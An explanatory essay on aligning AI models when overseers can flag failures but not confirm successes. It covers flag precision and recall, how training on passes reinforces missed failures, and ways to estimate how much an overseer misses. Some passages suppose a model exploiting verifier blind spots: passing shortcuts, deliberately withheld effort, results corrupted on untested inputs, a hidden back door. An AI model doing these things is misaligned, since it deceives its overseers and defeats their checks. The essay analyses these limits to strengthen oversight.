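# Aligning models when overseers can recognize failures but not successes

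## What it means to recognize failure but not success

Developers shape an AI model's behaviour partly by having an overseer check its outputs and then making the outputs that do well more likely. The overseer can be a person, a test program or another model. In much of the work people now give AI models, the overseer can point to a real flaw in an output but cannot confirm that an output without a visible flaw is good. For example, a reviewer who breaks into a program has shown that it has a security hole, but a week of failed attempts is much weaker evidence that it has none. Overseers have the same problem when they check scientific claims and long plans.

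The data-transfer software curl, which has more than 20 billion installations, was a clear case of this in August 2026. On August 24 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, posted that three vulnerabilities were pending for the next release and that two AI review systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security, were finding nothing more. Within days, a system from the security company AISLE produced 29 reports, and curl's security team accepted six of them as real vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This account comes from the vendor's own article, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), which does not say what happened to the other 23 reports. Still, curl's maintainers decided which findings were real, and Stenberg announced ten vulnerabilities with the September release in *Security Advisories: curl 8.22.0* (2026).

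One of the six shows what a demonstrated failure looks like. An application can tell curl to replace the set of certificate authorities it trusts. According to curl's *wolfSSL CA-cache hit overrides callback* (2026), a version of curl built on the wolfSSL encryption library could then silently restore a cached set and accept a certificate that the application meant to reject. Anyone can set up that configuration and watch curl accept the wrong certificate. The empty lists of August 24 gave nobody anything comparable to reproduce, because they recorded only that some searches had found nothing.

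### Flags and passes

A **flag** is an overseer's judgement that an output has failed. A **pass** is an output in which the overseer found no failure, though it may still be bad. A bad output that passes is a **missed failure**, and a good output that the overseer flags is a **false flag**.

The literature has no settled names for these two errors. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call a missed failure a "false positive" because they count a pass as the positive result. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on doing economic theory with AI assistance, uses the same term for a false flag.

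Xu and colleagues also supply numbers that make the distinction concrete. They had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, look for errors in solutions to olympiad-level problems. Scaled to 1,000 solutions, the rates they report work out to roughly these counts:

| | Bad output | Good output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 62 (correct flags) | 3 (false flags) | 65 |
| **Pass** | 433 (missed failures) | 502 (good passes) | 935 |
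| **Total** | 495 | 505 | 1,000 |

**Flag precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are failures, here 62 out of 65, or just over 95%. **Flag recall** is the share of all failures that the overseer flags, here 62 out of 495, or about 12.5%.

"This overseer reliably flags bad outputs" could mean that its flags can be trusted (high precision) or that it flags every bad output (complete recall). The model in the table has high precision but very low recall. If recall were complete, the problem would disappear, because the overseer would miss no failures and could recognize success simply by not objecting. The problem exists only when flags are trustworthy but incomplete. **One-sided oversight** means oversight with high flag precision whose passes still contain many failures.

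Even when recall is high, many of the outputs that pass can be bad if the model fails often. If a share *b* of outputs is bad, the overseer catches a share *R* of them (its recall), and it never flags a good output, then the bad share of the outputs that pass is *b*(1 − *R*) / (*b*(1 − *R*) + 1 − *b*). On one set of hard programming problems in the same paper, the tests caught 88% of the failures, but about 65% of the programs that passed were still wrong because the model had solved so few of the problems.

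### The formal definition

Xu and colleagues call this regime one-sided verifiability. Let *x* be a problem and *y* a proposed solution. In slightly simplified notation, the true verdict *t* is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not, and nobody sees it during training. What training does see is the verdict *r* of a **verifier**, meaning any person, program or model that checks outputs and supplies the training signal. It is 0 for a flag and 1 for a pass. Two conditional probabilities describe the verifier:

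- q_neg = Pr(*t* = 0 given *r* = 0), the flag precision
- q_pos = Pr(*t* = 0 given *r* = 1), the share of passes that are missed failures

A verifier is one-sided when q_neg is high and q_pos "remains non-negligible". The definition sets no thresholds, so one-sidedness comes in degrees. One-sidedness also depends on the source of the outputs being judged. Training is meant to change the mix of outputs a model produces, and both probabilities can change as a result.

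High flag precision is easy to achieve when a check tests a condition that every good output must satisfy. A correct program has to return the right answer on a given test input, so a program that returns a wrong one has failed, provided the test itself is sound. Xu and colleagues treat such tests, along with format and domain constraints in logic puzzles, as having a q_neg of 100% by construction. But a language model that searches for errors may object to a good step, so its flag precision needs to be measured.

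*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses "one-sided verification" for a different goal, which is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of valid ones, such as 5%. Human experts then review whatever passes. Limiting the share of valid solutions rejected does not guarantee high flag precision. Suppose 990 of 1,000 outputs are good. A verifier that wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs raises about 50 false flags and at most 10 correct ones, so most of its flags are wrong. But valid solutions are rare in the research problems that Nie and colleagues have in mind, so a verifier that meets their goal there will usually have high flag precision too.

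### Where the asymmetry comes from

Much of the asymmetry comes from the logical form of the claim an overseer has to judge. "No input breaks this program" is a claim about every input. One input that breaks the program refutes it, but a million harmless inputs don't prove it, because the next one might break the program. In *Structured programming*, a working document from August 1969, Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a machine testing a billion every second would need around 10²² years to try them all.

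This is slightly too strong as a general rule. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that you can prove a function with a finite set of inputs correct by trying them all, which takes 256 tests for a function of a single byte. Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the text of the program, since a proof covers all the inputs at once. So the asymmetry applies when there are more cases than anyone can check and nobody has a proof.

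The gap between recognizing failure and recognizing success widens as a program grows. Dijkstra noted that if a program has *N* components and each is correct with probability *p*, the chance that the whole program works is at most *p* to the power *N*. With 100 components that are each 99% likely to be correct, that limit is about 37%. A reviewer can justify flagging the program by finding one broken component, but can justify certifying it only if all 100 are correct.

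Scientific laws have the same form, since a law is supposed to hold always. The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that no number of white swans verifies "all swans are white", but one black swan shows it to be false. Popper also held that surviving a test gives no reason to think a theory even likely to be true. That claim is too strong for an overseer with known error rates. In the table above, a solution picked at random is good 50.5% of the time and one that passed is good 53.7% of the time, so a pass from that verifier is very weak evidence that a solution is good.

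Refutation is also less conclusive in science than in code. A prediction depends on a theory and many other assumptions, such as how the instruments work, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws seemed to require, astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. An overseer who had flagged Newton's theory because of this discrepancy would have been mistaken.

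Long use and repeated checking are less reliable at exposing flaws than one might hope. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) concerns a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project that underpins most server firmware. Extra checks add little if they miss the same errors. *Theorist Toolbox* gives the example of a flawed lemma that both the system proposing an argument and the system attacking it accept, so the error would survive any number of rounds between them.

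### The reverse case

Some tasks reverse this asymmetry. A single unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no finite search could refute the claim. Similarly, a decryption key that unlocks a file is plainly a success, but a thousand keys that don't unlock it fail to show that no working key exists. When a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step. If the checker accepts the proof, it is valid, but a rejection rules out only that attempt and leaves open whether the theorem has a proof at all.

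*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks tasks by the quality of the feedback a learner receives. It places program testing at the level of one-sided evidence, where evidence eventually refutes wrong hypotheses but never confirms the right one. Type checking and formal proof checking belong to the level above, direct verification, where checking a solution is easy but searching for one is hard.

Whether overseers can recognize success depends more on the form of the claim than on the field of work. AISLE's system had to find vulnerabilities in curl, and curl's maintainers could confirm each one by reproducing it. A developer who wants a model to write code with no vulnerabilities, perhaps in the same files, has to judge a claim about every input. Finding one vulnerability shows that the model failed, but the developer has no comparably good way to confirm that it succeeded.

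### How a verdict becomes training

A language model assigns a probability to every output it could give to a prompt. Researchers call the model in training a **policy** and write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability it assigns to output *y* given prompt *x*. A **reward** is a number that scores an output, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag. **Reinforcement learning** samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

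GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Xu and colleagues use as a baseline, scores each output against others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training raises or lowers the output's probability, and how strongly. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which 4 pass and 12 are flagged as failures. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each flagged attempt about −0.58. If two of the four passes are undetected failures, they also get +1.73, and training reinforces them as strongly as the good answers. Negative-only training avoids this by lowering the probability of flagged outputs and never directly rewarding passes.

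Developers usually also limit how far the policy may move. They keep a copy of the model from before this training, the **reference model**, and subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the **KL penalty** its name:

KL = Σ π(*y*|*x*) · log( π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and π_ref is the reference model. Each term compares an output's new probability with its old one, and outputs that the policy now favours count most. In its simplest form, training maximizes the average reward minus λ times this quantity, where the developer chooses λ.

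Suppose the reference model takes a certain shortcut 1% of the time, the shortcut always passes, and the model's other answers pass 40% of the time. Raising the shortcut to 50%, with the proportions among the other answers unchanged, lifts the average reward from about 0.41 to 0.70, a gain of 0.29. The KL divergence of this change is about 1.61, so the penalty is 0.16 when λ is 0.1, which is less than the gain, and 0.32 when λ is 0.2, which is more. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, regardless of whether the shortcut is a good answer, so a larger λ holds back a real improvement as much as a trick that gets past the verifier.

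## Measure how many failures the overseer misses

Before training a model on an overseer's flags, a developer needs to know the overseer's flag precision and flag recall. Precision is fairly easy to measure because someone can check the existing flags. Recall takes more work because it also depends on the failures the overseer missed.

### Check the flags first

To measure precision, the developer draws a random sample of flagged outputs and asks an adjudicator, someone with the time and skill to settle each case, whether each one really failed. If the adjudicator confirms 190 of 200 failures, precision is about 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92% to 98%.

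*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and they had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. That is a flag precision of 61.5%, which is too low for one-sided oversight. A developer who skipped this step and trained on those flags would have penalized many correct answers.

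Precision can also vary with the difficulty of the problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models judge solutions without an answer key and found that they flagged correct solutions more often on harder problems. The models tended to work out their own answer and compare, and on hard problems their own answer was often wrong. These wrong answers appeared in 39.1% of the false flags on the hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the models in that study falsely flagged 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A sample of flags on easy problems would therefore be a poor guide to precision when training on hard ones.

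The adjudicator should check the stated flaw as well as the verdict, because an overseer can reject a bad output for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) found that GPT-4o could tell flawed from correct solutions to graduate-level science questions about as well as Claude Opus 4, but was clearly worse at naming the actual error.

### Why the flags do not reveal recall

Suppose an overseer flags 100 of 1,000 outputs and every flag is right. The overseer may have caught all of 100 failures, or only one in eight of 800. With no false flags, the flag rate *f* equals the failure rate *b* times the recall *R*, and the developer sees only *f*.

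Machine-learning researchers study this problem as **positive-unlabelled learning**, in which the data contain some confirmed members of a class and many unlabelled examples. Here the class is failures, so a "positive" is a bad output, and the confirmed positives are the outputs the overseer flagged. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. Many people have undiagnosed diabetes, so a record that doesn't mention diabetes may belong to someone without the disease or to someone who hasn't been diagnosed.

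Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, state that progress is impossible without some assumption about which positives get a label. They assume that every positive has the same chance *c* of getting one, whatever its features. For an overseer, the positives are failures and *c* is its recall, the share of failures it catches. The assumption then means that every miss is a **random miss**, one unrelated to the features of the output. A **systematic miss** depends on features that a model can learn to produce.

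If all misses are random and some failures are unmistakable, recall can be estimated from the flags. The developer trains a second classifier to predict from an output's features *x* whether the overseer will flag it. Its prediction *g*(*x*) should equal the probability that the output is bad, times the recall *c*. When the features make it certain that an output is bad, that probability is 1, so *g*(*x*) equals *c*. Elkan and Noto therefore estimate *c* by averaging *g*(*x*) over held-out labelled positives, which here are flagged outputs. On artificial data with 500 positives, 20% of them labelled, and 1,000 negatives, their estimate was 0.1928, close to the true 0.2.

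Real overseers are unlikely to miss failures at random. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that the labelled examples may be the more obvious ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs have an obvious flaw and the overseer catches half of them. Another 300 have a subtle flaw that the overseer never flags and the classifier can't distinguish from good outputs. The classifier learns that outputs with the obvious flaw get flagged half the time, so the method estimates a recall of 50%. The true recall is 50 out of 400, or 12.5%. The developer can't detect the other 300 from the flags, so estimating recall requires other evidence.

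### Plant known flaws

The developer can gather such evidence by inserting flaws into some outputs, mixing these with unaltered ones, and counting how many of the inserted flaws the overseer finds.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples of this in scientific manuscripts. In one kind of edit, the abstract reports a 2.5× speed-up while the results still report 2.25×. Another reverses a statement that the researchers trained and tested on separate data, although the set-up described elsewhere still shows that they did. An attentive reviewer can catch either error from the manuscript alone.

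FindTheFlaws supplies ready-made tests in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts wrote the flawed science solutions, while models made the errors in the medical set on their own. Recchia and colleagues gave the solutions to several models from 2024 and 2025 and checked whether each model named the error that the experts had recorded. The best model did so for 69.1% of 191 flawed science solutions and 80.4% of 160 flawed medical ones. A single clinician scored 34.4% on the medical set.

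Some of the missing 31% in science reflects disagreement about where a solution first goes wrong, rather than missed failures. Even with the correct solution alongside the flawed one, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the solution's author about the first error only 78.5% of the time. The type of flaw matters at least as much as the field. When arguments about Python programs reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the best model identified the fault in 40.1% of cases.

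Recall on planted flaws measures how often the overseer catches flaws of that type. Recchia and colleagues warn that their planted flaws may differ from the errors of a model that is deceptive or trained to win debates. It makes sense to report recall separately for each type of flaw, and to plant flaws that resemble the model's own past failures.

The overseer should not be told how many flaws to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.582 for reporting the right number of errors without a hint and 0.988 when the prompt disclosed the number. Its score for how well its descriptions matched the real errors barely changed, from 0.201 to 0.202, so the hint helped it report the right count without finding more of the errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did match more of the real errors after the hint, but that improvement would also inflate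 an estimate of how it performs in ordinary use, where nobody can supply the count.

The original output may also have flaws of its own. Under one-sided oversight, nobody can certify that it has none, so an overseer that reports an unlisted flaw may be right. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an answer key of this kind that turned out to be incomplete. For their new tests, the researchers coded the rules twice, separately, and kept a task only if the full set of violations matched the key. This check confirms that the key is complete for the coded rules, but it can't rule out other flaws. Where no such rules exist, an adjudicator has to review unexpected flags before anyone counts them as false.

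### Check some passes more thoroughly

Testing the overseer on planted flaws doesn't measure how often it misses the failures that the model actually produces. To measure that, the developer can take a random sample of the outputs the overseer passed and apply a check that is too slow or expensive to use on every output, such as a long test suite, a replication, or several days of an expert's time.

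The language model that looked for errors in olympiad solutions, described above, correctly flagged 62 of 1,000 solutions and let 935 pass. Suppose a developer who didn't know the answers had experts check 100 of the 935, and they found 46 wrong. That would suggest about 430 missed failures and a recall of 62 / (62 + 430), or 12.6%. Even 100 checks would be enough to show that the overseer misses most failures, since the 95% interval for recall runs from about 10.6% to 15.5%.

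*Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that recall and the bad share of passes are not independent evidence. If the failure rate and the pass rate are known, either one can be calculated from the other, so reporting both does not confirm either.

The more thorough check makes errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. If the more thorough check also accepts bad outputs, which is harder to notice, the developer counts too few missed failures and overestimates recall.

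### Compare two independent reviewers

When no better check exists, two reviewers can examine the same work separately, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many failures both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in the next catch.

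Suppose one reviewer finds 40 flaws in a program, a colleague finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The colleague found 20 of the 40 flaws on the first reviewer's list, which suggests that the colleague finds about half of all flaws. If 30 flaws are half of the total, there are 60. The two reviewers found 50 different flaws between them (40 + 30 − 20), so they missed about 10. In general:

estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

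*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives this estimate by assuming that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The reviewers may differ in skill. In the example, the first reviewer's recall is about 67%, the colleague's is 50%, and their combined recall is 83%. The same calculation works when counting flagged outputs instead of individual flaws.

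Shared blind spots make the result too optimistic. Suppose the program has 40 more flaws that neither reviewer knows how to recognize. The counts stay at 40, 30 and 20, so the estimate is still 60 when the true total is 100. The reviewers believe they have found 83% of the flaws when they have found only 50%.

Even without a complete blind spot, the estimate comes out too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each of two reviewers finds an easy flaw 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 45 flaws. Because most of these are easy ones, the overlap is large, at 32.5. The formula then gives a total of about 62 flaws, which would mean the reviewers missed about 5 instead of the actual figure of more than 42. If the reviewers specialize in different kinds of flaw, their lists overlap little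 and the estimate comes out too high.

Researchers have tested capture-recapture on software inspections, in which engineers read code or design documents to look for defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, concluded that software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the faults that remain. They proposed correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more favourable. They simulated inspections under 48 combinations of reviewer skill and flaw difficulty and tested whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. The best version, which used the statistician Douglas Chapman's correction for small counts, did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. A rough estimate can be good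 enough for that decision, but a developer who needs the recall itself should treat the two-reviewer figure as an upper limit unless they have good reason to think the reviewers' blind spots differ.

Two AI models are a doubtful pair because they may miss the same failures. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading AI judges were so correlated that the panel gave only about as much information as two independent votes. A fuzzer, which runs a program on many unusual inputs, and a person who reads the program's code are more likely to miss different things. The formula also fails if both lists are empty, because it then divides zero by zero. So when the two AI systems were finding nothing more in curl in August, their results gave no basis for estimating how many bugs were left.

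### How much real checkers miss

Xu and colleagues measured recall for three kinds of checker by comparing their verdicts with a fuller check. The checkers judged outputs from two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, before either was trained on the verdicts. Each cell gives the 4B figure, then the 8B figure.

| Task | Checker | Flag precision | Flag recall | Bad share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
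| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 100% / 100% | 91.3% / 91.4% | 20.7% / 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 100% / 100% | 89.2% / 88.0% | 24.0% / 25.9% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 100% / 100% | 87.9% / 82.5% | 64.5% / 66.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Constraint checks | 100% / 100% | 34.8% / 56.2% | 73.0% / 77.5% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model checking its own answers | 95.8% / 97.4% | 12.5% / 8.8% | 46.3% / 44.4% |

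The public tests catch most wrong programs, even though there are on average only 1.9 per problem in CodeContests and 2.6 in LiveCodeBench. The full suites, which Xu and colleagues used as ground truth, average 12 and 40 tests per problem. A wrong program that passes the full suite counts as correct, so the true share of wrong programs that the public tests catch may be somewhat smaller.

For the logic puzzles, the checker confirms that an answer has the right format and uses permitted values, without checking it against the puzzle's clues, so an answer that puts every person in the wrong house can pass. The mathematics checker has low recall partly because Xu and colleagues told it to flag a solution only if it could name a specific error that changes the answer, and to pass the solution when in doubt. These instructions also help to explain why its flags are so reliable.

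On the logic puzzles, the checker caught a larger share of the 8B model's failures than of the smaller model's, but a larger share of the 8B answers it passed were wrong. This is because the 8B model failed more often. The reported rates imply that about 89% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 81% for the smaller model.

### What an absence of flags supports

The overseer may also flag nothing in a large batch of outputs. The developer can then put an upper bound on the failure rate, but only with an estimate of the overseer's recall.

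Suppose the overseer examines *n* independent outputs, and *f* is the share of such outputs that it would flag in the long run. The chance of seeing no flags is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

This limits how often the overseer flags outputs, and the failure rate can be much higher. Since the overseer flags a share *R* of the failures, *bR* can be no larger than *f*, and so:

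*b* ≤ 3 / (*nR*)

With 3,000 outputs and no flags, the upper bound on the flag rate is 0.1%. If the overseer's recall is 0.9, the failure rate is at most about 0.11%, or three to four bad outputs in 3,000. If recall is 0.125, the failure rate could be as high as 0.8%, or 24 bad outputs, and the developer would need 24,000 outputs without a flag to bound it at 0.1%.

Recall is usually an estimate, so it is safer to divide by the low end of its range. For the overseer with a recall between 10.6% and 15.5%, that gives a bound of 0.94%. Confidence in this bound is somewhat less than 95%, because either the batch or the recall estimate could be misleading.

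The recall must also hold for the failures that this model would produce. If the overseer never catches failures of that kind, its recall for them is zero, and 3,000 unflagged outputs put no upper limit on the failure rate. A batch without flags contains no known failures to test this on, so the developer has to rely on planted flaws or a more intensive check of the outputs that the overseer passed.

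### Measure again as the model improves

A recall measurement may no longer hold when the model changes, even if the overseer stays the same. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, so the drop is unlikely to come from the models failing on different problems.

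Recall seems to have fallen because the strong models made a different kind of mistake. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Strong models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, producing a tidy solution with a wrong answer. For a developer with 3,000 outputs and no flags, a fall in recall from 0.68 to 0.17 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from about 0.15% to 0.59%.

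This study compared different models and did not follow one model through training. Xu and colleagues measured recall, the share of failures that the public tests catch, before and after training a 4B model on CodeContests. After training with GRPO, which rewards passes, recall was lower and a larger share of the model's passes were bad. After their own negative-only training, recall rose slightly from 91.3% to 92.4%, and the share of passes that were bad fell from 20.7% to 16.6%. So recall does not have to fall as a model improves, and how it changes depends partly on whether training rewards the failures that the tests miss.

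Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. Planted flaws also need to reflect the model's mistakes at both stages, since flaws based on an early version's mistakes may be much easier to spot than the mistakes the model makes by the end.

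## Work out what flags can and cannot settle

A developer who has an estimate of the overseer's recall can work out the most that training on its flags could achieve. Even in the best case, where every flag is right and training removes every flagged output, some failures remain, and a short calculation shows how many.

### Divide the outputs into four groups

Suppose a model attempts a programming problem many times. Of its outputs, 30% are good answers and 50% are catchable failures, which the overseer always flags. Another 18% are missed failures. The last 2% are empty answers or refusals, which pass because they contain no error to flag. The overseer's flag precision is 100%, and its recall is 50 out of 68, or about 74%.

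Removing every flagged output leaves half of the original outputs. The remaining shares must add up to 1, so each of them doubles:

| | Good answers | Catchable failures | Missed failures | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| **After** | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

This is a real improvement, since the failure rate falls from 68% to 36% and good answers become twice as common. But missed failures and empty answers also become twice as common, so there are still five good answers for every three missed failures.

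Now suppose a second model gives good answers 18% of the time and missed failures 30% of the time, with the other shares unchanged. The overseer flags the same half of its outputs and raises the same objections. Removing the flagged outputs leaves 36% good answers and 60% missed failures. A developer who sees only the flags can't tell which of the two models they have. The reference model, not the overseer, determines the proportions among the outputs that pass.

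### Derive the same result for KL-regularized training

Developers can't simply delete outputs from a model. They usually train it to maximize the average reward minus the KL penalty described above, whose strength is λ. (Many papers write β instead.) If *r*(*y*) is the reward for output *y*, a little extra probability on that output changes the objective at the rate

*r*(*y*) − λ log( π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ) − λ

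At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every output, because otherwise the developer could do better by moving probability from an output with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Solving for π gives

π*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/λ) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every pass has the same reward, so training multiplies the probability of every pass by the same factor, exp(1/λ)/*Z*. When one pass is divided by another, this factor cancels. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point this out for two correct answers, and the algebra is the same for a good answer and a missed failure.

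In the worked example, the optimum depends on λ as follows:

| | Good answers | Catchable failures | Missed failures | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| λ = 1 | 0.439 | 0.269 | 0.263 | 0.029 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.589 | 0.018 | 0.354 | 0.039 |
| λ close to 0 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.360 | 0.040 |

A weaker penalty removes more of the catchable failures, but the ratio of good answers to missed failures is 5 to 3 in every row. Actual training updates only approximate this optimum and can shift the ratio.

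Changing the form of the penalty doesn't help either. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that accepted outputs also keep their reference proportions when the divergence is reversed, going from the reference model to the policy. The paper's own method applies the penalty only among accepted outputs. At its optimum, the model produces only accepted outputs, again in their reference proportions.

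Researchers often want this result. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim for it in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, because training often leaves a model with fewer ways of solving a problem. They show that filtering out rejected answers gives the distribution closest to the original model, in KL divergence, among those containing only accepted answers. They tested their method on proofs in the formal language Lean, where an accepted proof is valid. Under one-sided oversight, the same target would preserve the variety of both good answers and missed failures.

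There is also a limit on how much more likely training can make a good answer. If a share *q* of the reference model's outputs pass, training multiplies the probability of each passing output by at most 1/*q*, which is 2 in the example. An excellent solution with a reference probability of one in a million would reach at most two in a million. An output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

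### Do the calculation for each problem

The bad share of passes, measured over a whole set of problems, may not equal the failure rate that ideal training would reach. If it did, training would barely lower the failure rate with the olympiad checker described above, while with the public tests on CodeContests, the reported rates imply that it would fall from about 75% to 20.7% for the smaller model.

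These estimates are probably too optimistic because they pool all the problems. Suppose the model attempts two problems 100 times each. On the easy one, 90 answers are good and the overseer flags the other 10. On the hard one, every answer is wrong, and the overseer flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 100 unflagged answers, only 10 are bad. But training adjusts the probabilities for each problem separately. After it removes the flagged outputs, the model always gets the easy problem right and always gives a wrong answer that the overseer misses on the hard one, so half of its answers are bad.

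Removing flagged outputs helps most on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. If the model can't produce a good answer to a problem, the only outputs that can remain after filtering are failures the overseer missed and empty answers. A developer who checks a sample of unflagged outputs more thoroughly should therefore sample each problem separately, or at least each level of difficulty, before predicting what training will do.

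### What a pass leaves open

Without a KL penalty, any policy whose outputs all pass earns the maximum reward. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a language model that never states a falsehood but is useless, because its only output is "I am a language model".

Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose a developer asks a model to speed up a program without changing its results, and the overseer flags any version that returns a different result in testing. The model could return the program unchanged, or make it 5% faster when it could have made it 50% faster. A weaker model's best effort might be exactly the same 5% faster program, so inspecting the output couldn't show whether the model withheld effort. The new version might also corrupt the results for a rare input that nobody tests. None of these outputs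 would be flagged, so they would all earn a reward of 1, the same as an excellent and correct program.

The developer can enable the overseer to flag some of them by asking for more. If the program must run at least 20% faster, the overseer can time it and flag the unchanged version and both 5% improvements. But a model capable of a 50% speedup can still stop at 20%, and the overseer still misses the rare corrupted result.

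### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists draw a related distinction between two kinds of requirement on a running program. A **safety property** requires that something bad never happens, and a **liveness property** requires that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the terms in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined liveness.

The definitions treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs it allows. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at some identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. A liveness property is one that any finite beginning of a run can be extended to satisfy. A finite record can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property.

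Suppose an AI agent is told to restore a failed payment service without deleting any customer records. The ban on deletion is a safety property, and an overseer can flag a violation as soon as the log shows one deletion. The requirement to restore the service eventually is a liveness property. However long the service has been down, the agent might still restore it later, so an overseer can never be certain that the agent has failed.

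Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a goal *P*, the two parts are:

- *S*, the runs in which *P* never becomes unreachable, meaning that every finite beginning could still continue in a way that satisfies *P*
- *L*, the runs that either satisfy *P* or have already left *S*

A run that belongs to both parts of the split must satisfy *P*. An overseer who flags only definite failures can't flag a run until *P* is out of reach, so even a perfect one can enforce only *S*. If the agent can always still restore the service, *S* requires only that it not delete any records, and an agent that waits forever satisfies that.

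A deadline changes this. "Restore the service within an hour" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for something good, because an hour without service violates it. Developers can nearly always set a deadline, so they can usually make doing nothing a failure that overseers can flag.

This works for the payment service because anyone can check whether it is running. If the task is to explain a disease by Friday, the deadline ensures only that the overseer has an explanation by then. In the four-way example, also flagging the empty answers would leave 62.5% good answers and 37.5% missed failures. The ratio would still be 5 to 3, and missed failures would make up a slightly larger share of the answers that pass than when empty answers passed too.

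Safety violations can also go unflagged. By definition, a finite record of the run contains the violation, but the overseer may not recognize it. An agent that hides a back door in the payment service has violated a safety property even if no reviewer ever finds the back door.

### Try to infer the rule behind the flags

A learner could remove the flagged outputs and also try to infer from them the general rule that separates failures from everything else. Learning theorists have studied since the 1960s whether examples of only one kind are enough to infer such a rule.

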